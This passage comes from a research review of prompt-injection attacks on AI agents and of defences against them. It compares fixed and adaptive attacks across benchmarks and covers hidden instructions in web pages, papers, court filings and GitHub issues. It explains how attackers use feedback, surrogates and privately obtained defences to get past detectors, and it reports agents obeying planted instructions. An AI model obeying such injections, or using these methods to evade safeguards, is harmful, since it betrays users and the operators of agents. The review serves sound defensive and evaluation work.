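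The models also rank differently on the two tests. GPT-5.5 was the hardest of these four to attack with the original injections, but adaptive attacks succeeded on it twice as often as on Sonnet 5. Success rates also depended on the attacker's goal. When the injection had to change something in an application, not just the agent's answer, adaptive attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time on Sonnet 5 and 28.5% on GPT-5.5.

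### When feedback adds little

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive injections on two small open models. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. The gap was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, at 11.5 percentage points.

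Averaging over all the attacks gives a different picture. These are the results on Qwen3-4B for five kinds of fixed attack and six adaptive methods:

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
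| RETA (their own) | 2.9% | 2.9% |

On the undefended model, the average adaptive method did no better than the average fixed attack. Feedback helped mainly against defences that stopped nearly all the fixed attacks. PIGuard, a classifier trained on known injections, was one such defence, but the adaptive attacks did about as well against it as against the undefended model. This suggests that feedback is most useful for finding wording that a defence doesn't recognise.

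The comparison isn't quite fair, because He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. That choice should favour the adaptive attacks, which makes their poor average on the undefended model more surprising. RETA trains the agent on deliberately varied attacks and teaches it to check each action against the user's request. None of the six adaptive methods succeeded against the RETA-trained agent in more than 10% of cases.

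Defences that don't depend on recognising an attack's wording can also hold up. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a cheap adaptive attack on five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini. It sometimes got past four of them, including PIGuard, where its success rate rose from 0% to 28%. The exception was Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks written specifically to defeat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for standard ones. Rewording an injection doesn't help much if the rules forbid the action the attacker wants. But a more persistent attacker might do better than these hand-written attacks, and Progent made the agent less useful. On one set of tasks, in a copy of the messaging app Slack, the agent completed 20.8%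 with Progent, down from 47.5% without it.

### Deceptive pop-ups

Agents that browse the web can be attacked through a page's visual content as well as its text. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) placed pop-ups on copies of ten websites. The pop-ups looked like ordinary notices, but their buttons led to a page or download that the attacker controlled. An attack succeeded if the agent typed into a fake sign-in form, granted a permission or requested the file.

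The fixed attack used the same pop-ups whatever the defence. The adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked and could revise each page over up to ten rounds, using the defence's explanations or the agent's responses. The researchers tested one agent that sees only screenshots and another that also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields:

| Defence | Screenshots only, fixed | Screenshots only, adaptive | With page elements, fixed | With page elements, adaptive |
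|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| In-Context Defense | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| WARD-2B | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| Average of all defences tested | 78.2% | 91.9% | 81.4% | 92.0% |

Feedback made the attack much stronger against SnapGuard. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, and an attacker who sees the detector's measurements can adjust the page to pass that check. Most other defences barely reduced the fixed attack's success, so feedback could add only a few points.

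Against the detector WARD-2B, the design of the pop-up mattered far more than feedback. WARD-2B stopped every attack from an older collection whose pop-ups openly stated what the attacker wanted, but hardly any of the new fixed pop-ups, which hid the attacker's aim. An open-loop attacker with a better design can therefore defeat a defence that stopped every older fixed attack it was tested on.

The researchers also took pages that had worked on an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B and showed them to agents built on Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B, without querying the new agents first. Average success across the defences was between 84% and 95%, depending on the model and the type of agent. These rates count only pages that had succeeded on the Qwen agent in at least two of three runs. With the SnapGuard defence and the agent that receives page elements, 149 of the 180 pages qualified, and they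 succeeded 91.3% of the time on Gemma. Even if the other 31 had all failed, the rate would have been about 76%, compared with 15.9% for the fixed pop-ups on the Qwen agent.

In these tests, the new agents used the same defence as the old one, so the attacker had already practised against the target's detector without ever querying the target. Anyone who can buy or download a defence can practise against it in private, then attack open-loop with much of the benefit of feedback. A secret or customised defence would prevent this.

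### Blocking fixed attacks still has value

A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can adapt. *RAISED* (2026), which describes another defence for agents, accordingly claims robustness only against injections chosen independently of the defended model.

But some attackers can't adapt, and others won't make the effort. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the success of AgentDojo's template from 30% to zero. That is a real obstacle for someone who sends the same injection to thousands of inboxes, and Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend detectors as a limited defence against unsophisticated attacks. However, PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting had almost no effect on the agent's usefulness, but it reduced the template's success only from 30% to 28%.

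### What feedback costs

A closed-loop attacker has to query the target, whose owner may notice. GCG's 256,000 evaluations would take about three days at one per second, and few ordinary users send close to that many requests. An open-loop attacker can run the evaluations on a surrogate model, where the target's owner can't see them.

Attacks that work directly with readable text need far fewer queries. In the AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded. Some defences slow the attacker down even when they eventually fail. PIGuard raised the median on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46, while Spotlighting raised it only to 14. An attacker can easily hide a few dozen queries among a chatbot's normal traffic, but planting instructions in a company's email is riskier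 because each failed attempt leaves a message that somebody might find.

The strongest recent models are harder to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust target was Gemini 4 Argon. Attacks by another copy of the model succeeded 13% of the time with 150 queries each, and 34% with the largest budget tested.

Attackers benefit from more detailed responses as well as from more queries. In older work on image classifiers, Suya and colleagues report that the best attack using only the target's chosen label succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks using the target's confidence in every label almost always succeeded. Language models show a similar pattern. The 2026 swarm attacks worked better when the attacker could read the target's reasoning. In a contest run by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants could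 watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. Together they succeeded in all 29 scenarios where the researchers also ran the automated search, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

Sometimes the target's responses give the attacker nothing useful. *RAISED* tested a published adaptive method against its own and other defences, but for most combinations of model and defence no attempt earned any reward, so the method had nothing to improve on. The paper rightly doesn't count this as evidence of robustness, since a better attacker might find a first partial success and build on it.

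An attacker can also reduce the number of queries by preparing on surrogates first. Suya and colleagues made altered images on four surrogates, sent them to the target image classifier, and then used queries only on the images that had failed. This took 117 queries on average, compared with 2,317 without surrogates.

### How open-loop are published "transfer" results?

Many transfer studies unintentionally give the attacker some feedback, most commonly by choosing the attack's settings based on their success on the target. The choice of settings can matter a great deal, as it did for SRA+ on GPT-5.

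Even deciding when to stop optimising is difficult without feedback. In tests on image classifiers, Suya and colleagues found that attacks soon succeeded every time on the surrogates, while their success rate on the target was still low. With more steps, one attack's success rate on the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. On a target trained to resist altered images, however, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the attack's loss on the surrogate kept improving. An attacker therefore couldn't use either success or loss on the surrogate to decide when to stop. GCG and IAU-FOA also became less successful on their targets when run for too long.

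Reporting the best of several results also exaggerates the success rate, even when the settings are equally good. Suppose researchers try ten settings on 50 requests each, and every setting has a true success rate of 20%. Some settings will do better than others by luck, and the highest measured rate will be about 29% on average.

Replaying only attacks that worked on the surrogate has a similar effect. The overall chance of success on the target is

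P(target) = P(surrogate) × P(target | surrogate) + P(fails on surrogate) × P(target | fails on surrogate)

Studies that test only the attacks that worked on the surrogate report P(target | surrogate), the chance that such an attack also works on the target. If 30% of attacks work on the surrogate and 70% of those also work on the target, 21% of all attacks work on both. The attacker's overall success rate is that 21% plus the share of attacks that fail on the surrogate but work on the target. The 70% figure is right for an attacker who can discard attacks that fail on the surrogate, such as a spammer who needs only one working message, but not for one who needs an answer to a particular request.

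Lenient judge models also inflate the results. An attack optimized against a judge model can get a high score without achieving its goal. Nasr and colleagues saw this in one of their own tests, where the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, so they checked all of their successful attacks by hand.

Image studies have another problem, which is that the surrogate and target often share training data. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found such overlap in nearly all the attacks they reviewed. To avoid it, they trained new surrogates on photographs they had collected from the web. The attack lowered the targets' accuracy by 72% when it used four surrogates that shared the targets' training data, and by 58% to 61% when it used four of the new ones. The new surrogates had also learned far fewer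 categories, so the shared data may not explain the whole difference. Overlap can also be realistic, since a real attacker can download the same public photographs as the developer.

Preparing several attacks helps an attacker without feedback only if they can send more than one. If each attack has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but the attacker can't tell which one worked. This doesn't matter if they can send all ten and need only one success, as when one of ten emails gets an agent to forward a document. If they can use only one, such as a single picture that has to get past a moderator, their chance is still 10%. An attacker with feedback can find the text that works and reuse it, whereas one without feedback has to send all ten to every new target.

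A clean open-loop test would therefore need to meet several conditions:

1. The researchers fix the attack, its settings, the stopping point and the number of attempts before they send anything to the target.
2. They tune the attack only on other models, and give the attacker only the data and knowledge of the defence that a real one could obtain.
3. They send every attack they prepared, including those that failed on the surrogate.
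4. They report success on the first attempt separately from success within several.
5. They set the standard for success in advance, use a judge that played no part in making the attack, and check a sample by hand.
6. They run the same requests without an attack, and again with an adaptive attacker who has the same number of attempts.

The most reliable way to meet the first condition is to test a model released after the attack was finished. Gray Swan's rerun on Gemini 3 Pro came close to doing this, but it replayed only attacks that had already succeeded on another model.

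## How much harm can one attack do when many products run on a few models?

An attack that works on one model could affect every product that uses that model, and sending each extra copy costs almost nothing. A low success rate is therefore less reassuring when thousands of companies run agents on the same few models. People have planted thousands of instructions for AI systems in web pages, code repositories, research papers and court filings, but most documented cases are attempts with no confirmed victim.

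### One thousand agents and a 1% chance

Suppose an attacker sends the same message to AI agents at 1,000 companies, and it has a 1% chance of hijacking each agent. On average it hijacks ten, whether or not the agents tend to fail together. But if they do, the attack is much more likely to hijack far more than ten.

If the agents fail independently, the total will almost always be between 2 and 20, and the chance that 100 or more fall is less than one in 10⁶⁰. If all 1,000 run one model and respond identically, there is a 99% chance that none falls and a 1% chance that they all do. Real agents are probably somewhere in between:

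| How the 1,000 agents fail | None falls | 100 or more fall | All 1,000 fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.004% | Practically never | Practically never |
| In five groups of 200, each group with its own model | 95% | 5% | Practically never |
| On one model, but with different set-ups | 90% | 5% | Practically never |
| On one model, all together | 99% | 1% | 1% |

The third row assumes the message has a 10% chance of overcoming the model's own resistance. If it does, it has only a 10% chance of hijacking each agent, because the companies use different prompts, tools and filters.

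More generally, if each of *n* agents falls with probability *p*, and the results for any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number hijacked is

√( *n p* (1 − *p*) (1 + (*n* − 1) ρ) )

If an attack has a 1% chance of compromising each of 1,000 agents, the standard deviation of the number compromised is about 3 when the correlation between agents' outcomes (ρ) is 0, 32 when ρ is 0.1 and 99 when ρ is 1. Even a weak correlation therefore makes the outcome much less predictable.

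An attacker who needs only one success, such as a single stolen password, would prefer independent agents, because at least one of them will almost certainly be hijacked. If the agents are identical, that attacker has only a 1% chance. Identical agents would be better for an attacker who wants widespread disruption and can keep trying. If the attacker sends 100 different messages, each with an independent 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one hijacks all 1,000 agents.

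If every hijacked agent does the same amount of damage, correlation between failures doesn't change the expected total. Correlation increases the total if simultaneous failures are harder to repair, for instance because every company needs the same few specialists at once.

A 1% success rate in the laboratory could mean anything from every attack working once in a hundred tries to one attack in a hundred working every time.

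### Do different models fail together?

Researchers worried about shared algorithms before chatbots became common. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied decision-makers, such as employers, who all screen applicants with the same algorithm. They proved that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker's alternative. If one employer wrongly rejects a good candidate, the others will make the same mistake, whereas an employer using a separate, slightly worse method might have accepted the candidate.

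In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of "outcome homogenization", or how often different systems reject the same people. Their work supports the "component sharing hypothesis", according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which is that systems with the same training data or underlying model reject the same people more often.

Researchers disagree about how harmful monoculture is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that several algorithms provide better information than one when the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. The quality of the single model also matters for attacks. If everyone moves to a model that is much harder to hijack, the average number of victims falls, even though the remaining failures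 are more correlated.

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so buying from two suppliers doesn't guarantee two different sets of weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of older models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

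*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer test, found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models that agree on wrong answers also aren't necessarily vulnerable to the same attacks. The injection tests on web agents by Korgul and colleagues give more direct evidence of shared vulnerability. Of their 630 injections, 80 worked on GPT-5, 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1, and 71 worked on both. About 35 would have worked on both if success on one model were unrelated to success on the other. The correlation is about 0.35, even though the models come from different developers. Both models ran in the same agent software on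 the same websites, so the correlation between real products is probably lower.

New models may also inherit weaknesses from old ones. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which can pass on the larger models' flaws. It proposes measuring robustness across a pool of models, because separate scores don't show whether the models all fail on the same inputs.

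### One model in many different products

Companies that use the same model can still differ in how easily an attack hijacks their agents. In Russinovich's replay of old injections, removing two warnings from the prompts more than tripled the success rate on one small model.

Added defences can make an even larger difference. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, using 40 test cases. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time without an added defence, 20% with MELON, and 5% with PromptArmor, another defence against injections. With CaMeL, a system that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, the rate was 2.5%, which is a single success in this small test.

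An attack's success also depends on how the product reads the page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different instructions found on real websites. The models followed the planted instruction 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received its HTML, and 0.2% when they received the server's complete response. Plain text removes signs that an instruction was hidden from human readers, such as the comment tags around it.

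The lowest figure is misleading because the complete responses were often too long for the models, which failed to produce a usable answer about a quarter of the time. A structured snapshot of the page is a fairer comparison, since it caused few such errors and still kept the success rate to 1.1%.

These differences make it unlikely that one attack would hijack every product that uses a model. But many companies probably install the same agent software and keep its default prompt and settings, so their agents would share more than just the model.

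### Hidden messages to reviewers and judges

Some researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that a July 2025 audit found 18 preprints with such text, often in white or microscopic type. The instructions typically asked for a favourable review. The audit did not establish that the instructions had changed any decisions.

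Hiding instructions for AI reviewers in a paper is usually an open-loop attack, because authors don't know whether a reviewer will use AI, let alone which model or prompt. But they can practise on public chatbots. In controlled tests, hidden instructions affected AI reviews, though much less with some models than with others. Authors may not even need hidden instructions, since in one experiment, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average.

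An attacker may know very little about the target. In July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion in a Connecticut court with instructions in white, 3-point type telling any AI model that read it to agree with the filing. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the court didn't use AI to review filings, so the attack had no target, and someone at the court noticed the extra white space. When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, it ruled against the plaintiff. Asked about the hidden text, ChatGPT replied that it had ignored the instructions and that they damaged the plaintiff's credibility.

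The attempt harmed the plaintiff more than anyone else. The judge required the plaintiff to file everything on paper and in person from then on, but didn't impose a fine, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*. The plaintiff called the hidden text an "audit" of the court's systems, but kept hiding messages in later filings after the court objected.

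Courts in Brazil have been stricter. *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), an article by the law firm Mintz, describes a court that fined two lawyers for using hidden white text in a petition to tell the court's AI to review the petition but not challenge it. In a case from Bahia, the court's AI system detected the hidden prompt, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

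### Packages with invented names

Attackers can also exploit mistakes that models make without any planted instruction. When models write code, they sometimes recommend a software package that doesn't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes "slopsquatting", in which an attacker registers a package under such a name and waits for a developer or coding agent to install it. If a model tends to invent the same name repeatedly, every copy of it could lead users to the same malicious package.

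*PackMonitor* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 16 models, which found that 19.7% of the packages the models recommended didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. More recently, *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented packages in up to 10% of routine tasks and in 40% to 73% of tasks designed to provoke the mistake.

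Half of the suspicious names that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged already belonged to packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Raj and Sahu describe these packages as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. But a lookalike isn't necessarily malicious, and its presence on PyPI doesn't prove that a model led anyone to install it.

Slopsquatting doesn't have to be open-loop. An attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the package names they invent most often, and register those names. If the victim's agent runs one of those models, the attacker has already studied the target without ever contacting the agent. The attack is open-loop only if the attacker guessed the name or got it from a model the agent doesn't run.

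### Thousands of planted instructions, few serious ones

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the Common Crawl archive for about 4,000 phrases that suggest planted instructions. They added results from two search engines for internet servers and confirmed 15,387 instructions to AI systems, most of them written by site owners. The largest category, with 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. There were 4,093 instructions meant to protect data from copying, 3,096 meant to make bots reveal themselves, and only 13 meant to steal data.

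Most of these texts were copies. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and the most common one, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Its copies' chances of success aren't independent, because a model that ignores one will probably ignore most of the others.

In the replay on 13 models, the instructions succeeded in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% on small open models and 0.6% on closed ones. The models had no tools and only summarised pages, so a success could be as harmless as a summary in German.

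Google scanned several snapshots of the same public archive and also found mainly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep bots away. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't find significant numbers of advanced attacks. Both surveys probably missed some attacks, because they searched for known phrases and the archive leaves out most social media. They would also miss any instructions that a malicious site shows only to AI agents.

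Attacks on GitHub, where developers share code, are rarer but more targeted. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined about 143 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments. They found 43 attacks hidden from human readers, about one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 19 tried to steal passwords or other secrets, and 19 targeted projects of six large companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

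Nine of the 43 attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had apparently read the project's public configuration files. These attacks are still open-loop, because the attackers could read the files without querying the agent. But one attacker posted the same request twice, the second time in disguised characters, perhaps because the first had failed. Six attacks would have sent data to services that record incoming requests, so the attacker would have learned that the agent had obeyed. Security researchers often use these services, so some of the 43 may have been tests.

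Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five recent models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, carried out all or part of eight (19%). The other four models, GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models, carried out none. When they removed hidden comments from the text, Luna carried out none. Nakibly and Babo didn't establish whether any attack had succeeded on a live project, but 34 of the attacks were still online in November 2026, where any new agent could read them.

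### Scams and a cloud company's own injection

Criminals have started to use planted instructions too. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a scam page selling "military glasses" contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it as an advertisement. Each attempt hid or encoded the instruction differently, which makes sense for an attacker who doesn't know how the reviewer reads pages. But a model that refuses the request however it is presented would refuse all 24. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad reviewer.

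Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two other live campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. One was a payment scam posing as software documentation, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers also manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find the pages.

A company whose service many agents already use doesn't need to attract them. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a developer noticed unusual error messages from Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool. The messages told AI agents to send back the user's login name, email address and IP address, along with the agent's model, task, instructions and tools. An open-loop attacker usually lacks these details about the agent and, with them, could prepare a better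 attack.

Alibaba Cloud said the messages were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending them. The developer supplied none of the data, and The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had. Alibaba Cloud hasn't disclosed whether it received any.

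## Does what models share point to defences?

The shared weaknesses that let attacks transfer between models do point to defences, because defenders can train against them or watch for them. But these defences mostly protect against attackers who can't adapt, and much of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. Limiting what a system can do once an attack has fooled it doesn't depend on how attacks transfer, so it holds up better when the attacker gets feedback.

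### Training models to have different weaknesses

A developer could train several models to have different weaknesses and combine their answers, so that an attack on one rarely fools the rest. Ordinary training doesn't produce these differences, because models tend to learn the same fragile patterns from the same data.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), Kariyappa and Qureshi trained image classifiers to have gradients that point in different directions, so that a small change that misleads one would have little effect on the others. ADP, another method from 2019, trained classifiers to disagree about the less likely labels. Neither worked well. In *DVERGE* (2020), Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that 60% to 70% of attacks still transferred between classifiers trained with ADP. With the gradient method, more than 80% transferred between two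 of the three classifiers. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers ran attacks on ADP for more steps and found it less robust than its first tests suggested.

DVERGE instead trains classifiers to ignore each other's fragile patterns. With two classifiers, A and B, it works like this:

1. The program takes a photograph of a dog and another of a cat.
2. It alters the dog slightly until one of A's inner layers represents it almost as it represents the cat.
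3. It trains B to label the altered picture "dog".
4. It swaps the roles of A and B and repeats.

B can still rely on fragile patterns, as long as they differ from A's. But in ordinary adversarial training, a model trains on images altered to fool it and has to give up fragile patterns altogether, which usually lowers its accuracy on normal images. Among three classifiers trained with DVERGE, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one also fooled another. All three had trained on the same small images, so models trained on the same data don't have to share weaknesses.

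### Why different gradients aren't enough

A gradient describes only the effect of a very small change to the input. If a model's response is jagged, the gradient's direction soon shifts as the change grows. Two classifiers' decision boundaries can run close together and still be perpendicular to each other almost everywhere, like two zigzag lines.

*TRS* (2021) makes this precise with an upper limit on how often a targeted attack transfers between two classifiers:

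P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ − ε*B*(1 + √((1 + *S*)/2)) − βε² )

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the classifiers' average losses on ordinary images, ℓ is the smallest loss either classifier gives the attacker's chosen label before the attack, and ε is the size of the change. *B* is the greatest gradient length, and *S* is the greatest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients. β caps how quickly a gradient can change, so a smooth model has a low β. The limit applies only when the denominator is positive.

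With the made-up values ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 0.1, ℓ = 5, ε*B* = 1 and β = 0, at most 6.7% of attacks transfer if the models' gradients are identical (*S* = 1). Making the gradients perpendicular (*S* = 0) lowers the limit only to 6.1%. If the models are also jagged enough for βε² to equal 2, the limit rises to 15.5%. Real transfer rates may be far below these limits, but the formula suggests that smoothness matters at least as much as gradient direction.

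Perpendicular gradients also may not stop an attacker who can target all the models at once. If *N* models have perpendicular gradients of equal length, a change along the sum of those gradients has 1/√*N* of the effect on each model that a change of the same size along that model's own gradient would have. With three models that is 58%, which may be enough for the attack to work.

*TRS* therefore trains classifiers to have both different gradients and smooth responses. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, attackers with full access changed pixels by only 1% of their range. A group trained only for different gradients fell to zero accuracy, while DVERGE kept 37.1% and TRS 50.5%. When transferred attacks made changes of about 6%, close to the limit in the recent image attacks, TRS kept just over 25% accuracy and the other methods less than 6%.

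DVERGE and TRS did less well in later tests. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, combined each method with ordinary adversarial training and ran 264 transfer attacks on the results. Under the most successful attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.6% for DVERGE and 66.7% for TRS. A single classifier with the best ordinary adversarial training kept 68.8%, so training a group of models brought no benefit.

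### Could competing developers do this?

DVERGE and TRS need every model's gradients during training, which competing companies are unlikely to give each other. Language models also share abilities that customers want, such as following a story, and no developer would remove one to make its model less like a rival's.

Developers can more easily differ in safety training and filters, and to some extent already do. For instance, Anthropic's models resisted forged conversations better than OpenAI's but did worse against fixed scripts. A customer could get some protection by using models from two developers, but would have to check that the models behave differently.

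Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) describe one way to check in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, turned each answer into a vector, and measured the distances between the models' vectors. A model's position relative to the others helped predict how vulnerable it was to jailbreaks, even when the prompts were harmless. By combining the positions with the results of about 50 test attacks, they could identify the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of about 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But two models can be equally vulnerable overall and still fail on different prompts, so a customer would also need to test both with the same attacks. Attackers could use the same measure to choose a surrogate if they found enough of the target's published answers.

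### Different safeguards around one model

A developer can also put several different safeguards around a single model. If two safeguards miss an attack with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their misses were unrelated, but 5.5% if ρ were 0.5.

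Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, looked for such overlap among seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. They optimised attacks against each safeguard separately and compared which of 100 harmful requests got through. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but no pair's failures overlapped detectably more than those from two runs of one attack on the unprotected model. Much of the overlap arose because the model answers some harmful requests more readily than others. Multiplying the safeguards' separate miss rates made the full stack look safer than it was, but these results don't establish that the safeguards share blind spots.

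Nearly all the protection came from a guard model, a separate model that checks prompts and answers. It cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. Another kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time. The full set of safeguards also refused 83% of the harmless requests in a test of borderline wording, which would make it unusable for many products.

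Those attackers knew which safeguard they faced and could adapt to it, so an open-loop attacker would probably do worse. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defences against attacks with a fixed number of attempts. No defence was best everywhere, but some combinations made models substantially safer with little loss of usefulness.

### Training against the attacker's surrogates

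An open-loop attacker has to prepare on a substitute for the target, often a public model. The defender can download the same model, make the same attacks and train against them. Ensemble adversarial training, published by Tramèr and colleagues in 2018, applied this idea to image classifiers by training one classifier on altered images crafted against several others. PubDef extends the idea to defend against an attacker who uses public models, doesn't train a surrogate and can't refine the attack through repeated queries.

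Sitawarin and colleagues treat attack and defence as a game. The attacker chooses a public model and an attack method, the defender chooses a classifier, and the defender's score is that classifier's accuracy on the altered images. In their first version, the attacker can use any of four public models, and the defender has four classifiers, each trained against attacks from one of those models. If both sides choose at random, each using the best possible probabilities, the defender's average score is 73.0%.

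But a defender can do better by training one classifier against all four. If *x*ᵢ is the version of image *x* made by the *i*-th attack, and πᵢ is the probability that the attacker uses it, the classifier *f* minimises the average of

*L*(*f*(*x*), *c*(*x*)) + Σᵢ πᵢ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *c*(*x*))

where *L* is the training loss and *c*(*x*) the correct label. With equal probabilities, this classifier scored between 90.4% and 96.3% against the four attacks. The defender doesn't have to guess which surrogate the attacker will use, because one model can learn to resist several.

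For the full test, they combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, giving 264 attacks per dataset, and reported accuracy under the worst one:

| Classifier | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.4% | 0.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Best ordinary adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% | 96.1% | 88.6% |

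PubDef gives up very little accuracy on normal images, which is unusual for this kind of defence. The ImageNet classifier was trained against only three public models and one attack method. Its accuracy was 70.6% against those attacks and 63.0% against the most effective of the other attacks, so most of the protection carried over to attacks it wasn't trained on. On CIFAR-10, training against all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point and lowered accuracy on normal images by about the same amount, so attacks from different public models must have a lot in common.

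An attacker could respond by training a private surrogate. *PubDef* does not test this, but it may need little data, since surrogates trained on 20 images have worked about as well as ones trained on the full dataset. The attacker could also train a copy of PubDef and attack that. PubDef covers only small changes to each pixel, not a picture with a different design.

The method should suit multimodal models, because the image attacks of 2026 use the same few public encoders, mainly versions of CLIP. A developer could train a private encoder to correctly represent images altered using those public encoders. Text is harder to cover, because nobody can list every way of rewording or disguising a request. The nearest example for language models is RETA's training on deliberately varied injections, which protected a small model against both fixed and adaptive attacks.

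### Using transfer as an alarm

A jailbreak that transfers to other models may also work on a tiny model that a defender can run cheaply. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, use this as a warning:

1. A very small "draft" model writes 20 answers to the user's prompt.
2. A guard model checks each answer together with the prompt.
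3. If the guard model flags more than 15% of the answers, the system refuses the request.
4. Otherwise the prompt goes to the main model. The user never sees the drafts.

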